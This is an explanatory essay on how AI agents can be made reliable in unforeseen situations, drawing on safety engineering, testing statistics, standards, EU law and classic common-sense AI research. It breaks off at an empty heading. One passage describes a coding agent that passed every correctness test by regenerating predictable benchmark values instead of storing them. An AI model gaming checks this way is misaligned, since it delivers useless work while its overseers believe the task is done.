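# Reliability and common sense in AI that must act in unforeseen situations

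## What is asked of a machine that must act in unforeseen situations

An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands, sending messages or driving, and receives the results. Designers prepare an agent for the situations they expect, but it must also behave acceptably in situations that no instruction covers. Computer engineers and AI researchers have long studied this problem, but they describe it in different terms.

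Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building and can use both the lift and the stairs. It has a parcel for the fourth floor, but the lift is out of order and the paint on the stairs is wet. No instruction covers this. A sensible porter would probably ring the recipient, leave the parcel at reception, or wait for the paint to dry if the parcel isn't urgent. The right choice depends on what the parcel contains, who needs it and what the building's manager would tolerate, none of which is written down.

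Competence, or capability, is what a system can do, and testers usually measure it as an average success rate, such as a robot delivering 97 parcels in 100. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should under stated conditions, over repeated attempts or over time. Two systems can be equally competent but differ in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate for each task. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds at every task half of the time scores 0. Both have an average success rate of 50 per cent, but only the first lets users learn which tasks to give it.

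Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings change, for instance when the stairwell is dim or the parcel is unusually heavy. Adaptability is the ability to notice that an assumption no longer holds and change course while keeping the goal. The painted stairs call for adaptability, because a machine that was only robust would climb them easily but leave tracks on every step.

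Writers define reliability differently. Rabanser's group counts robustness as one part of it, while Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, note that it has no standard definition across industries. They attribute unreliability in operation mainly to agents adapting too poorly to their unpredictable surroundings.

Novelty is a difference from past experience that matters to what the system is doing, so wet paint on the steps counts but new posters in the stairwell do not. Machine-learning researchers use a related statistical idea, distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Flehmig and colleagues separate covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, from semantic shift, where the right answers change. Winter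 light in the stairwell would be a covariate shift. Wet paint is closer to a semantic shift, because stairs can no longer be assumed passable. Flehmig and colleagues consider semantic shift the more serious threat because it invalidates rules the system has learned.

The porter has common sense, which the robot may lack. AI researchers have wanted it in machines since John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wrote "Programs with Common Sense" in 1958. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define it as a capacity for "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge in achieving ordinary, practical goals". By this definition, a robot that stores the fact that wet paint sticks to wheels has commonsense knowledge, but it has common sense only if it recalls that fact on the landing and changes its route. In their account, people use common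 sense mainly when something interrupts a routine, and turn to slower analysis if the quick answer fails. Brachman, interviewed for TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem*, described the quick answer as remembering something close enough to the new situation and adapting it.

### Fault, error and failure

The engineers' vocabulary goes back to a committee on terminology that two professional bodies formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Dependability includes reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences).

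In their scheme, a fault can cause an error, which can lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it affects anyone outside the system.

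Suppose the robot's route planner treats stairs as always passable. This fault is dormant while the lift works. When the lift breaks down, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a route over wet paint. The error may not lead to a failure if the decorator blocks the way, but if the robot climbs, the service fails. That failure becomes a fault for anything that depends on the robot, such as a clinic upstairs. The original fault may be in the trained model that interprets the camera images, or in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and carries out its actions.

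The scheme depends on what counts as "correct service". Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against the written specification, because the specification may itself be at fault. A delivery that follows every written rule but ruins the stairs is therefore a failure, though people may recognise it as one only from the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

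### What a reliability figure leaves out

The US standards institute NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. As a number it is a conditional probability:

R(t) = P(no failure before time t | C, S)

C is the range of operating conditions in which a system should work and for which its makers state its reliability. S is the standard that separates success from failure. A reliability figure has no meaning without both, and in an unforeseen situation both may be missing.

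To illustrate the effect of losing C, suppose the robot fails on 1 in 1,000 deliveries within its operating conditions. Suppose also that 1 delivery in 100 takes it outside those conditions, where it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 6 in 1,000. This is six times the stated rate, and most of the failures happen outside the operating conditions. Enough tests within those conditions can estimate the 1 in 1,000, but they can't estimate how often the robot will leave them or how often it will then fail.

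Losing S is worse because it leaves the failure rate outside the operating conditions undefined, not just unknown. There is no rate to measure until somebody decides, for example, whether leaving the parcel at reception counts as a delivery.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps. The model gap is the difference between the conditions developers assumed and the real ones, and the requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what people actually want. In one example, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when asked for them instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep what its clients send, and real values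 are not predictable. A mathematical proof of correctness would not have closed either gap, because it only establishes that a program meets the recorded requirements in the assumed environment.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can, in general, certify that either gap is closed, and that developers can only narrow the gaps with evidence from use. Their argument about the requirement gap seems compelling, because people can often judge a concrete outcome more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement.

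Earlier machines also had gaps between intended and specified behaviour, but they mostly worked well enough, in part because a person was present. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) attributes these gaps to the complexity of the surroundings and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver interprets situations, makes ethical judgements and knows the law, so the car's specification never had to cover these things. Without a driver, somebody must specify them or the machine must supply them.

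When manufacturers find a situation that a vehicle cannot handle, they usually add a function for it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that each such addition makes the vehicle more complex and less flexible, while the list of rare cases remains open-ended. If manufacturers promise good behaviour only within stated conditions, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that something must still keep the vehicle within those conditions, and by default this falls to the vehicle itself. The vehicle must therefore also recognise when a situation is new.

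### Problems that arrive without a definition

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, had already asked what it means for a problem to lack structure. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured one:

- A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
- The problem solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
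- It can also represent the possible moves.
- It can represent any knowledge that it might acquire about the problem.
- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of actions with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

An undefined problem, which Simon called "ill structured", has no fixed goal, set of options or test of success. His main example is the design of a house. The architect starts with no test to tell a right design from a wrong one. The possible materials run from concrete to ice and camel hide, and no model of the building predicts that the roof will leak. Architects manage because the task is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". They use memory and reference books to break it into smaller tasks that do have tests, such as designing a heating system that must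 hold a given temperature in the coldest weather expected.

Simon concluded that no real boundary divides well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that machines need no new kind of process to handle the ill-structured ones. He extended the argument to robots. A robot's internal picture of its surroundings always leaves things out, so the robot must keep revising it as information comes in. At each moment the robot works on a well-structured problem, but the problem keeps changing.

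This describes the delivery robot well, but Simon's optimism assumes that something will call up the right consideration at the right time. Simon himself acknowledged that some criteria in a design process may never come up. If nothing in the robot's processing connects fresh paint with wheels, the robot will solve the well-structured problem of how to get up the stairs, which is the wrong problem because it leaves out the paint.

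If designers cannot define a problem beforehand, they cannot list the right actions for it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) reaches this conclusion by comparing a toaster with a chess computer. A toaster's designer envisions bread and a heating element, but the toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so a cloth in the slot may catch fire. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have chosen each of its moves in advance. There are far too many positions to store a move for each, and the programmers played worse than Kasparov, so moves they picked would not have beaten him. They gave up predicting single moves, but they could justifiably predict that the moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules count as won.

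A general system has to work across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet met. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that for such a system there may be "no local specification of good behavior". Designers have to specify good behaviour through its consequences, for example as action that does not harm people, and this works only if the system itself extrapolates the consequences of what it does. Engineers cannot verify the system's behaviour in every context, so they must verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this resembles vouching for an aeroplane without any idea of how it will fly, and that it calls for some way to tell a sound assurance from wishful thinking.

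The step from chess to the world is weaker than the rest of the argument. The rules of chess define exactly what counts as a won position, but no rule defines an acceptable outcome for the parcel, the stairs and the people in the building. Specifying consequences instead of acts therefore still leaves a requirement gap, now in the definition of an acceptable outcome. A safety engineer could also reject the premise and keep the system out of contexts that nobody has examined. But for a system that does go everywhere, a list of approved acts is still not enough.

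A study cited in *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?* (Stankovic, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that common sense can serve as the standard in situations the written standard doesn't cover. People in the study often disagreed about whether a given output made common sense. Agreement was in the 80 per cent range for facts about technology but fell to near 50 per cent for matters of human behaviour and social norms. People may therefore also disagree about whether a robot may leave a parcel with the neighbours, since that depends on social norms.

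### Three readings of "without fault"

A buyer who asks for a robot that works "without fault" may mean that it never fails, a demand that nobody can meet if it is taken literally. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that builds controllers automatically from specifications will report that no such robot is possible, because without assumptions about the surroundings it must allow for walls that move and hit the robot. The result changes if the specification assumes that walls stand still. A requirement that something never happen therefore always depends on assumptions, and an unforeseen situation is one in which those assumptions may be false. Avižienis and colleagues say more bluntly that systems are never totally reliable or safe, because faults are unavoidable.

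The buyer may instead mean that the robot fails rarely. This matches a second definition of dependability in the same taxonomy, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Aviation has such a target, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Overambitious targets cause problems of their own. The first specification for a new American air traffic control system allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, and the 1994 contract relaxed this to 5 minutes. Engineers can measure how rarely a robot fails, but only relative to C and S.

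Or the buyer may mean that when the robot fails, it fails recognisably and with limited harm. Engineers call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting, and fail-safe if its failures are all minor. Such a system needs a fallback, something it does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping or handing over to a person. It also benefits from calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on a set of tasks should complete 80 per cent of them. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They also keep safety out of their average reliability score, because a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time can still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent, which the average would hide.

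This last reading is the most usable for unforeseen situations, because nobody has to know the right act in advance. NIST likewise asks that a system minimize potential harm to people when it is in an unexpected setting. The requirement is still demanding, because the mechanism that detects trouble can raise a false alarm or miss a service failure, and halting is harmless only in some circumstances. A robot that stops on the landing with a box of stationery has failed safely, but that may not be true if the box contains a patient's insulin.

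### Four views and what divides them

Researchers and engineers have pursued four main answers. Safety engineers set limits on where a system may operate and show that it is reliable within them. Brachman and Levesque, among others, hold that people must write common sense down in a form that machines can reason with. Others expect common sense to come from training larger models on more data. Still others hold that adaptation is a separate ability, which neither stored knowledge nor practised skill guarantees.

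Much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The case for learning at scale requires that skill carry over to unfamiliar settings and from well-defined problems to undefined ones. If it does not, the case for adaptation as a separate ability is stronger. Whether anyone still needs to write common sense down depends partly on how much of it current systems have. The safety engineers most need to know whether reliability follows from capability, in which case better models would need fewer limits, and whether stopping or asking for help can deal with the remaining failures.

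## The safety engineer's view: set limits and show reliability within them

Safety engineers work on machines that can kill people when they fail, such as aircraft and cars. Nobody can vouch for a machine's behaviour in conditions that nobody has described, so the maker describes the conditions in which the machine may work, shows that it is reliable in them, and provides a fallback for everything else. The delivery robot's conditions might be dry floors, working lifts and office hours. If the lift breaks down, the robot parks against a wall and calls reception. It never has to decide whether to climb the stairs, so it needs no common sense about wet paint.

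This approach is attractive because it replaces a question nobody can answer, whether the robot will behave well whatever happens, with smaller ones that people can measure, such as how often it fails on dry floors and how reliably it notices a broken lift. An outsider can check the answers without understanding how the robot's model works. Aviation is the best precedent. Airliners fly within approved limits and fatal accidents are very rare, although airliners also carry pilots who can deal with what the designers missed.

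### What a run without failures can show

Suppose the robot has made n deliveries without a failure, and a tester wants to know how high its failure rate could still be. If each delivery fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. As an upper bound, the tester takes the value of p at which a run this good would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

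(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean deliveries, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails on fewer than 1 in 100 deliveries. A claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean deliveries. If one delivery fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the same claim takes about 4,700 deliveries. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975.

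The numbers become discouraging when failures must be very rare. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Aviation's target for each possible failure of this kind is about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from accident statistics. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aeroplane's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours and divided this among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

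By the rule of three, showing that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours takes three billion flight hours without one. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 340.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

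The rates of more common failures are easier to bound. Reported injuries happen 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one could show statistically that a car's injury rate is no higher. Commercial fleets have since driven much further than that, but it still takes more driving to demonstrate the safety of a safer car.

### Why cleverer testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways engineers had hoped to shorten such tests. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testers running ten copies at once would expect to wait more than 114,000 years for one failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait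 114 years.

Developers normally repair a program whenever a test exposes a bug, so testers might extrapolate from the improvement instead of waiting. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight system that receives ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend held, the developers would reach that level by removing 23 bugs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

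Another idea comes from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part and use the majority output. Three teams could likewise write separate versions of a program. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But programming errors come from mistakes in reasoning, and different people may make the same ones. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

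Feasible tests also cannot establish that a particular set of versions is independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would be billions of hours apart on average. But if the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The same doubt applies when developers use one language model to check the work of another, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

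Butler and Finelli allow an exception when a system in use receives inputs rarely and testers can try inputs quickly in the laboratory. Testers can then demonstrate extreme reliability. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Some office agents may fit this case, because they handle few tasks a day and testers can run many copies in simulation. But somebody must also judge whether each result is right, and this often takes longer than producing it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, a maker who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

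Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by calculating how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Suppose every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, and the system runs for t hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. The system would have to run for about a billion hours without failing to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion.

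Testers usually know more than this. They may know that the developers had built similar systems that worked well, or that part of the program has been mathematically proved correct. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation on these grounds, arguing that nobody develops a car without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to existing confidence. The criticism is fair, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with tests raises the level of reliability anyone can justify without raising it far enough to support the one-in-a-billion claim. When the test is much shorter than the claim would require, nearly all the confidence comes from beliefs that the test could not check.

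Regulators approve aircraft without relying on tests of the whole machine. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the failure is not catastrophic. Designers add backups, isolate systems so that one cannot disable another, and leave margins for conditions nobody can foresee. They also calculate probabilities, but the FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

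The FAA's guidance exempts certain emergency equipment in the cabin from the probability rule, for a reason close to the problem of unforeseen situations. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define scenarios in which a maker might demonstrate the equipment's reliability. It instead accepts requirements for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

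Most AI agents do not need to meet aviation's figure. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their reliability metrics, suggests that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before users can ignore how the agents fail in the remaining cases. By the rule of three, testers could demonstrate such rates with 3,000 to 300,000 tasks completed without a failure. Testing at the upper end is expensive but possible, so the number of trials is not the main obstacle for these agents.

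### Why the trials must come from the conditions of use

The larger obstacle is choosing the trials. The rule of three holds only if testers draw the trials from the conditions in which people will use the system, and in the same proportions. The bound for any one condition depends only on the trials run in that condition. If 3,000 deliveries without a failure include 30 on days when the lift was out of order, the bound on the failure rate for such days is 3/30, or 1 in 10. If none of the deliveries went past wet paint, the rule gives no bound for wet paint.

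A hundred runs of the same delivery show how consistently the robot makes it, but they contain little more variety than a single run.

The effect on the overall failure rate is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of deliveries that take the robot outside the conditions of the test. In the worst case it fails on all of them, so the overall bound is roughly

3/n + e

More testing shrinks the first term but not the second. With 30,000 clean deliveries and e equal to 1 in 100, the bound is about 1 in 100, and 30 million clean deliveries would hardly improve it.

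The calculation also shows why engineers insist on a fallback. Suppose the robot notices most of the occasions when it has left its conditions, stops harmlessly, and overlooks only a share m. The bound becomes

3/n + e × m

If m is 1 in 100, the bound falls from about 1 in 100 to 2 in 10,000, a fifty-fold improvement, even though the robot has not learned to handle any new situations. This is the best quantitative argument for the engineers' approach.

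However, someone must then show that m, the fraction of unfamiliar situations in which the robot fails to notice the trouble, is small. By the rule of three, showing that m is at most 1 in 100 takes 300 unfamiliar situations in which the robot notices the trouble every time. These must also be a fair sample of the unfamiliar situations it will meet, and situations that testers invent may not be.

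Changes to the system are a further problem, because a clean record strictly applies only to the version that produced it. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day needs 300 days to complete 300,000, and its supplier may replace the underlying model before then. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* acknowledges that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong but still recommends the calculation as a best case, because a claim of great safety that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

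### How the standards respond

Car makers call a written statement of operating conditions an operational design domain. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineers' association SAE International, and covers restrictions such as road type, weather and time of day. A maker might limit a driverless taxi to mapped city streets, speeds below 45 miles an hour and days without snow. A car with what SAE calls high automation drives itself only within its domain. If it can't continue, it must make itself safe without a driver's help, for instance by pulling over. A car with full automation would drive wherever a human could.

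The domain also determines the standard of comparison. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American driving because they were considering fully automated cars. They note that a less automated car needs a different human benchmark. A car that drives only through dry suburbs should be compared with people driving in those conditions, because the overall average includes icy motorways.

However, a domain limits only the attributes it lists. The robot's domain might specify flooring, lighting and the number of people in the corridor. If nobody thought of paint, a robot on the freshly painted stairs is still within its domain, but in conditions its makers haven't tested. The robot may check every listed attribute without detecting the problem.

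ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, addresses this gap. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with parts that malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken, because its sensors or software were not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the robot, the areas look like this:

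| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The corridor is clear and the lift works. Engineers confirm by testing that the robot copes. | The robot misjudges steps in dim light. Engineers improve its camera or forbid stairs after dark. |
| **Unknown** | Someone hangs new posters in the stairwell. The robot would cope, but nobody has checked. | Someone paints the stairs. The robot would climb them, and nobody has thought of it. |

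The engineers try to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas. They reduce the known area by improving the vehicle or narrowing its domain. To reduce the unknown area, they must first find the scenarios in it by analysing past accidents, varying conditions at random in simulation and driving for long periods on real roads. Once they find a scenario, they can deal with it as a known one.

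Nobody can count the undiscovered unsafe scenarios, but engineers can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how often the vehicle meets one. If 30,000 hours of representative driving reveal no new unsafe scenario, the vehicle probably meets one less than once every 10,000 hours. This limit holds only if roads and traffic don't change and the engineers recognise unsafe scenarios when the vehicle meets them. The standard therefore requires the remaining risk to be acceptably low, but doesn't require the fourth area to be empty.

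UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous vehicles that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It requires the maker to provide a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a particular technology.

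The maker must also keep checking the safety case's assumptions after release. If the case assumes that the robot will find the stairs blocked once a month, and the robot finds them blocked three times in a week, the assumption is false, and the maker can revise the case before anyone is harmed. This deals with unforeseen situations better than any test before release, because the evidence comes from real use.

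A safety case can still be worthless if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had relied on that record instead of checking.

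### What European law requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this approach a legal duty. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Makers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the article, this resilience also covers faults in a system's surroundings, and makers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve it.

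Article 15 does not specify an acceptable failure rate. What counts as "appropriate" depends partly on the system's intended purpose, and the article leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A declared accuracy level holds only under the conditions in which the maker tested the system. The duty of resilience comes closer to addressing unforeseen situations, but makers will find it harder to know when they have met it.

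As of December 2026, makers do not yet have to comply with Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

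Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will not move if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

### The assistant with no natural boundary

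The main objection to the engineers' approach is that a general-purpose assistant has no natural boundary. Engineers can describe much of a car's surroundings by road type, speed and weather, but they have no comparable list for what people ask of an assistant. In one morning a user may want it to reword a will, explain a noise in the boiler and cancel a flight. People use such a system because it accepts requests that its makers did not foresee, so limits narrow enough to test would remove much of its value. Users also change their requests as they discover what the assistant can do, which makes past requests a poor sample of future ones.

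Some engineers accept much of this. Flehmig and colleagues expect an agent's reliability to suffer in use even if it earned a perfect score on balanced and unbiased data before release, because tests before release cover only some of the situations it may meet. The AI Act has a similar gap. Its Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them against attack, but does not impose a general duty of accuracy and robustness like the one in Article 15.

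Engineers reply that the boundary could be drawn elsewhere, for example around a particular use. Nobody can list everything a language model might do, but a clinic that uses one to book appointments can describe that job, test the model on it and pass everything else to a receptionist. Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to consider setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment, as aviation requires certification before service. They are more lenient towards tools whose output a person reviews. The AI Act's high-risk rules also apply to particular uses, regardless of the model.

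Engineers can also limit the agent's actions without restricting the requests it accepts. The harness can let an assistant draft messages but not send them, read a database but not delete from it, or spend no more than £50. These limits bound the damage the assistant can do, however strange the request. Aircraft designers similarly limit the effects of failures they cannot rule out.

If a customer refuses both kinds of limit, the engineer answers that nobody can state how reliable the assistant is. Demanding evidence is still reasonable, but when there is no boundary that evidence does not exist, and the customer is relying on the assistant without it.

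This reply is convincing about preventing damage but weaker about doing the job properly. The coding agent in Krentsel and colleagues' example had a narrow task, yet it produced a useless program without taking any forbidden action, by regenerating values instead of storing them. Limits also become less informative as permissions grow, because an agent that may run any command or write to anyone can cause harm in more ways than its owner can list. Flehmig and colleagues would add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows the agent's activity to a human operator, who can trigger a fallback. But a monitor that flags every unfamiliar input will also interrupt the agent when it would have coped, and a general-purpose assistant receives unfamiliar inputs all day.

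## The view that common sense must be written down and reasoned with

One of the oldest traditions in AI holds that a machine can use common sense dependably only if it stores everyday knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them. This tradition aims to build a robot with common sense about wet paint, which the engineers' robot doesn't need because it parks when the lift breaks down.

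Supporters of this view say that a general statement covers cases the machine has never met. For example, a rule about wet paint also applies to a freshly painted ramp. They add that people can check the reasoning. If the robot climbs the stairs anyway, its owner can read the steps that led to the decision, find the false or missing statement, and correct or add it in a sentence. Brachman and Levesque complain that self-driving cars cannot give reasons for their mistakes and that nobody can correct the cars by offering advice.

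### McCarthy's advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, first given as a talk in 1958, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. Programmers normally give a computer a sequence of commands, whereas people mostly instruct one another by describing a situation and saying what they want. McCarthy wanted to instruct the program by description too, because a description lets the listener use what it already knows. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and anything it is told.

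The example in the paper is a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program has premises such as these:

- The man is at the desk, and the desk and the car are both at home.
- Home and the airport are both in the county.
- If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- A person can walk between places at home, and a person who is at the car can drive it between places in the county.

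The program deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car, and that from there he can drive to the airport. It therefore issues the command to walk to the car.

None of the rules mentions this trip. If the program stored every possible drive between n places as a separate fact, it would need n(n − 1)/2 facts, or almost 500,000 for 1,000 places. One general rule replaces all of them and also covers any place added later.

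Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in the audience, objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the argument left out time. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy conceded that the model was too simple for practical problems, but held that it already raised the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. Researchers later solved several of these difficulties, but adding complexity remained hard.

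### The frame problem

To plan, a machine needs information about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to illustrate the difficulty. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

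The obvious remedy is to add statements, called frame axioms, about what each action does not change. With M actions and N changeable facts, this takes almost M × N statements. A modest robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need 99,500 if each action changed five facts. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *Actions*, put the count at about twice M × N, because a true fact that stays true and a false fact that stays false need separate statements.

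Their slides also explain a solution by the logician Ray Reiter, which Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, called simple but only "sometimes" available. Instead of asking what each action leaves alone, the designer takes each fact and lists everything that can change it. For the fact that an object x is broken, the result is a single statement, called a successor-state axiom. After any action, x is broken if and only if one of these holds:

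- The action was dropping x, and x is fragile.
- The action was exploding a bomb next to x.
- x was already broken, and the action was not repairing x.

Telephoning somebody is not on the list of actions that break a vase, so an unbroken vase stays unbroken during a phone call, and nobody has to write this down. The robot now needs 1,000 successor-state axioms, one for each fact, and 100 statements, one for each action, that say when the action is possible. It also needs statements that actions with different names are different actions. The axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fact.

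The saving depends on assuming that the designer has listed every way the fact can change. If the robot's axiom for usable stairs mentions barriers and floods but not painting, the robot will deduce that the stairs are still usable after the decorator has painted them. With the old frame axioms, a robot whose designer had never thought about painting would at least have been unable to conclude anything. The encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems right for known actions with known effects, but when the designer overlooks an effect, the solution leads the robot to deduce something false.

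### The qualification problem

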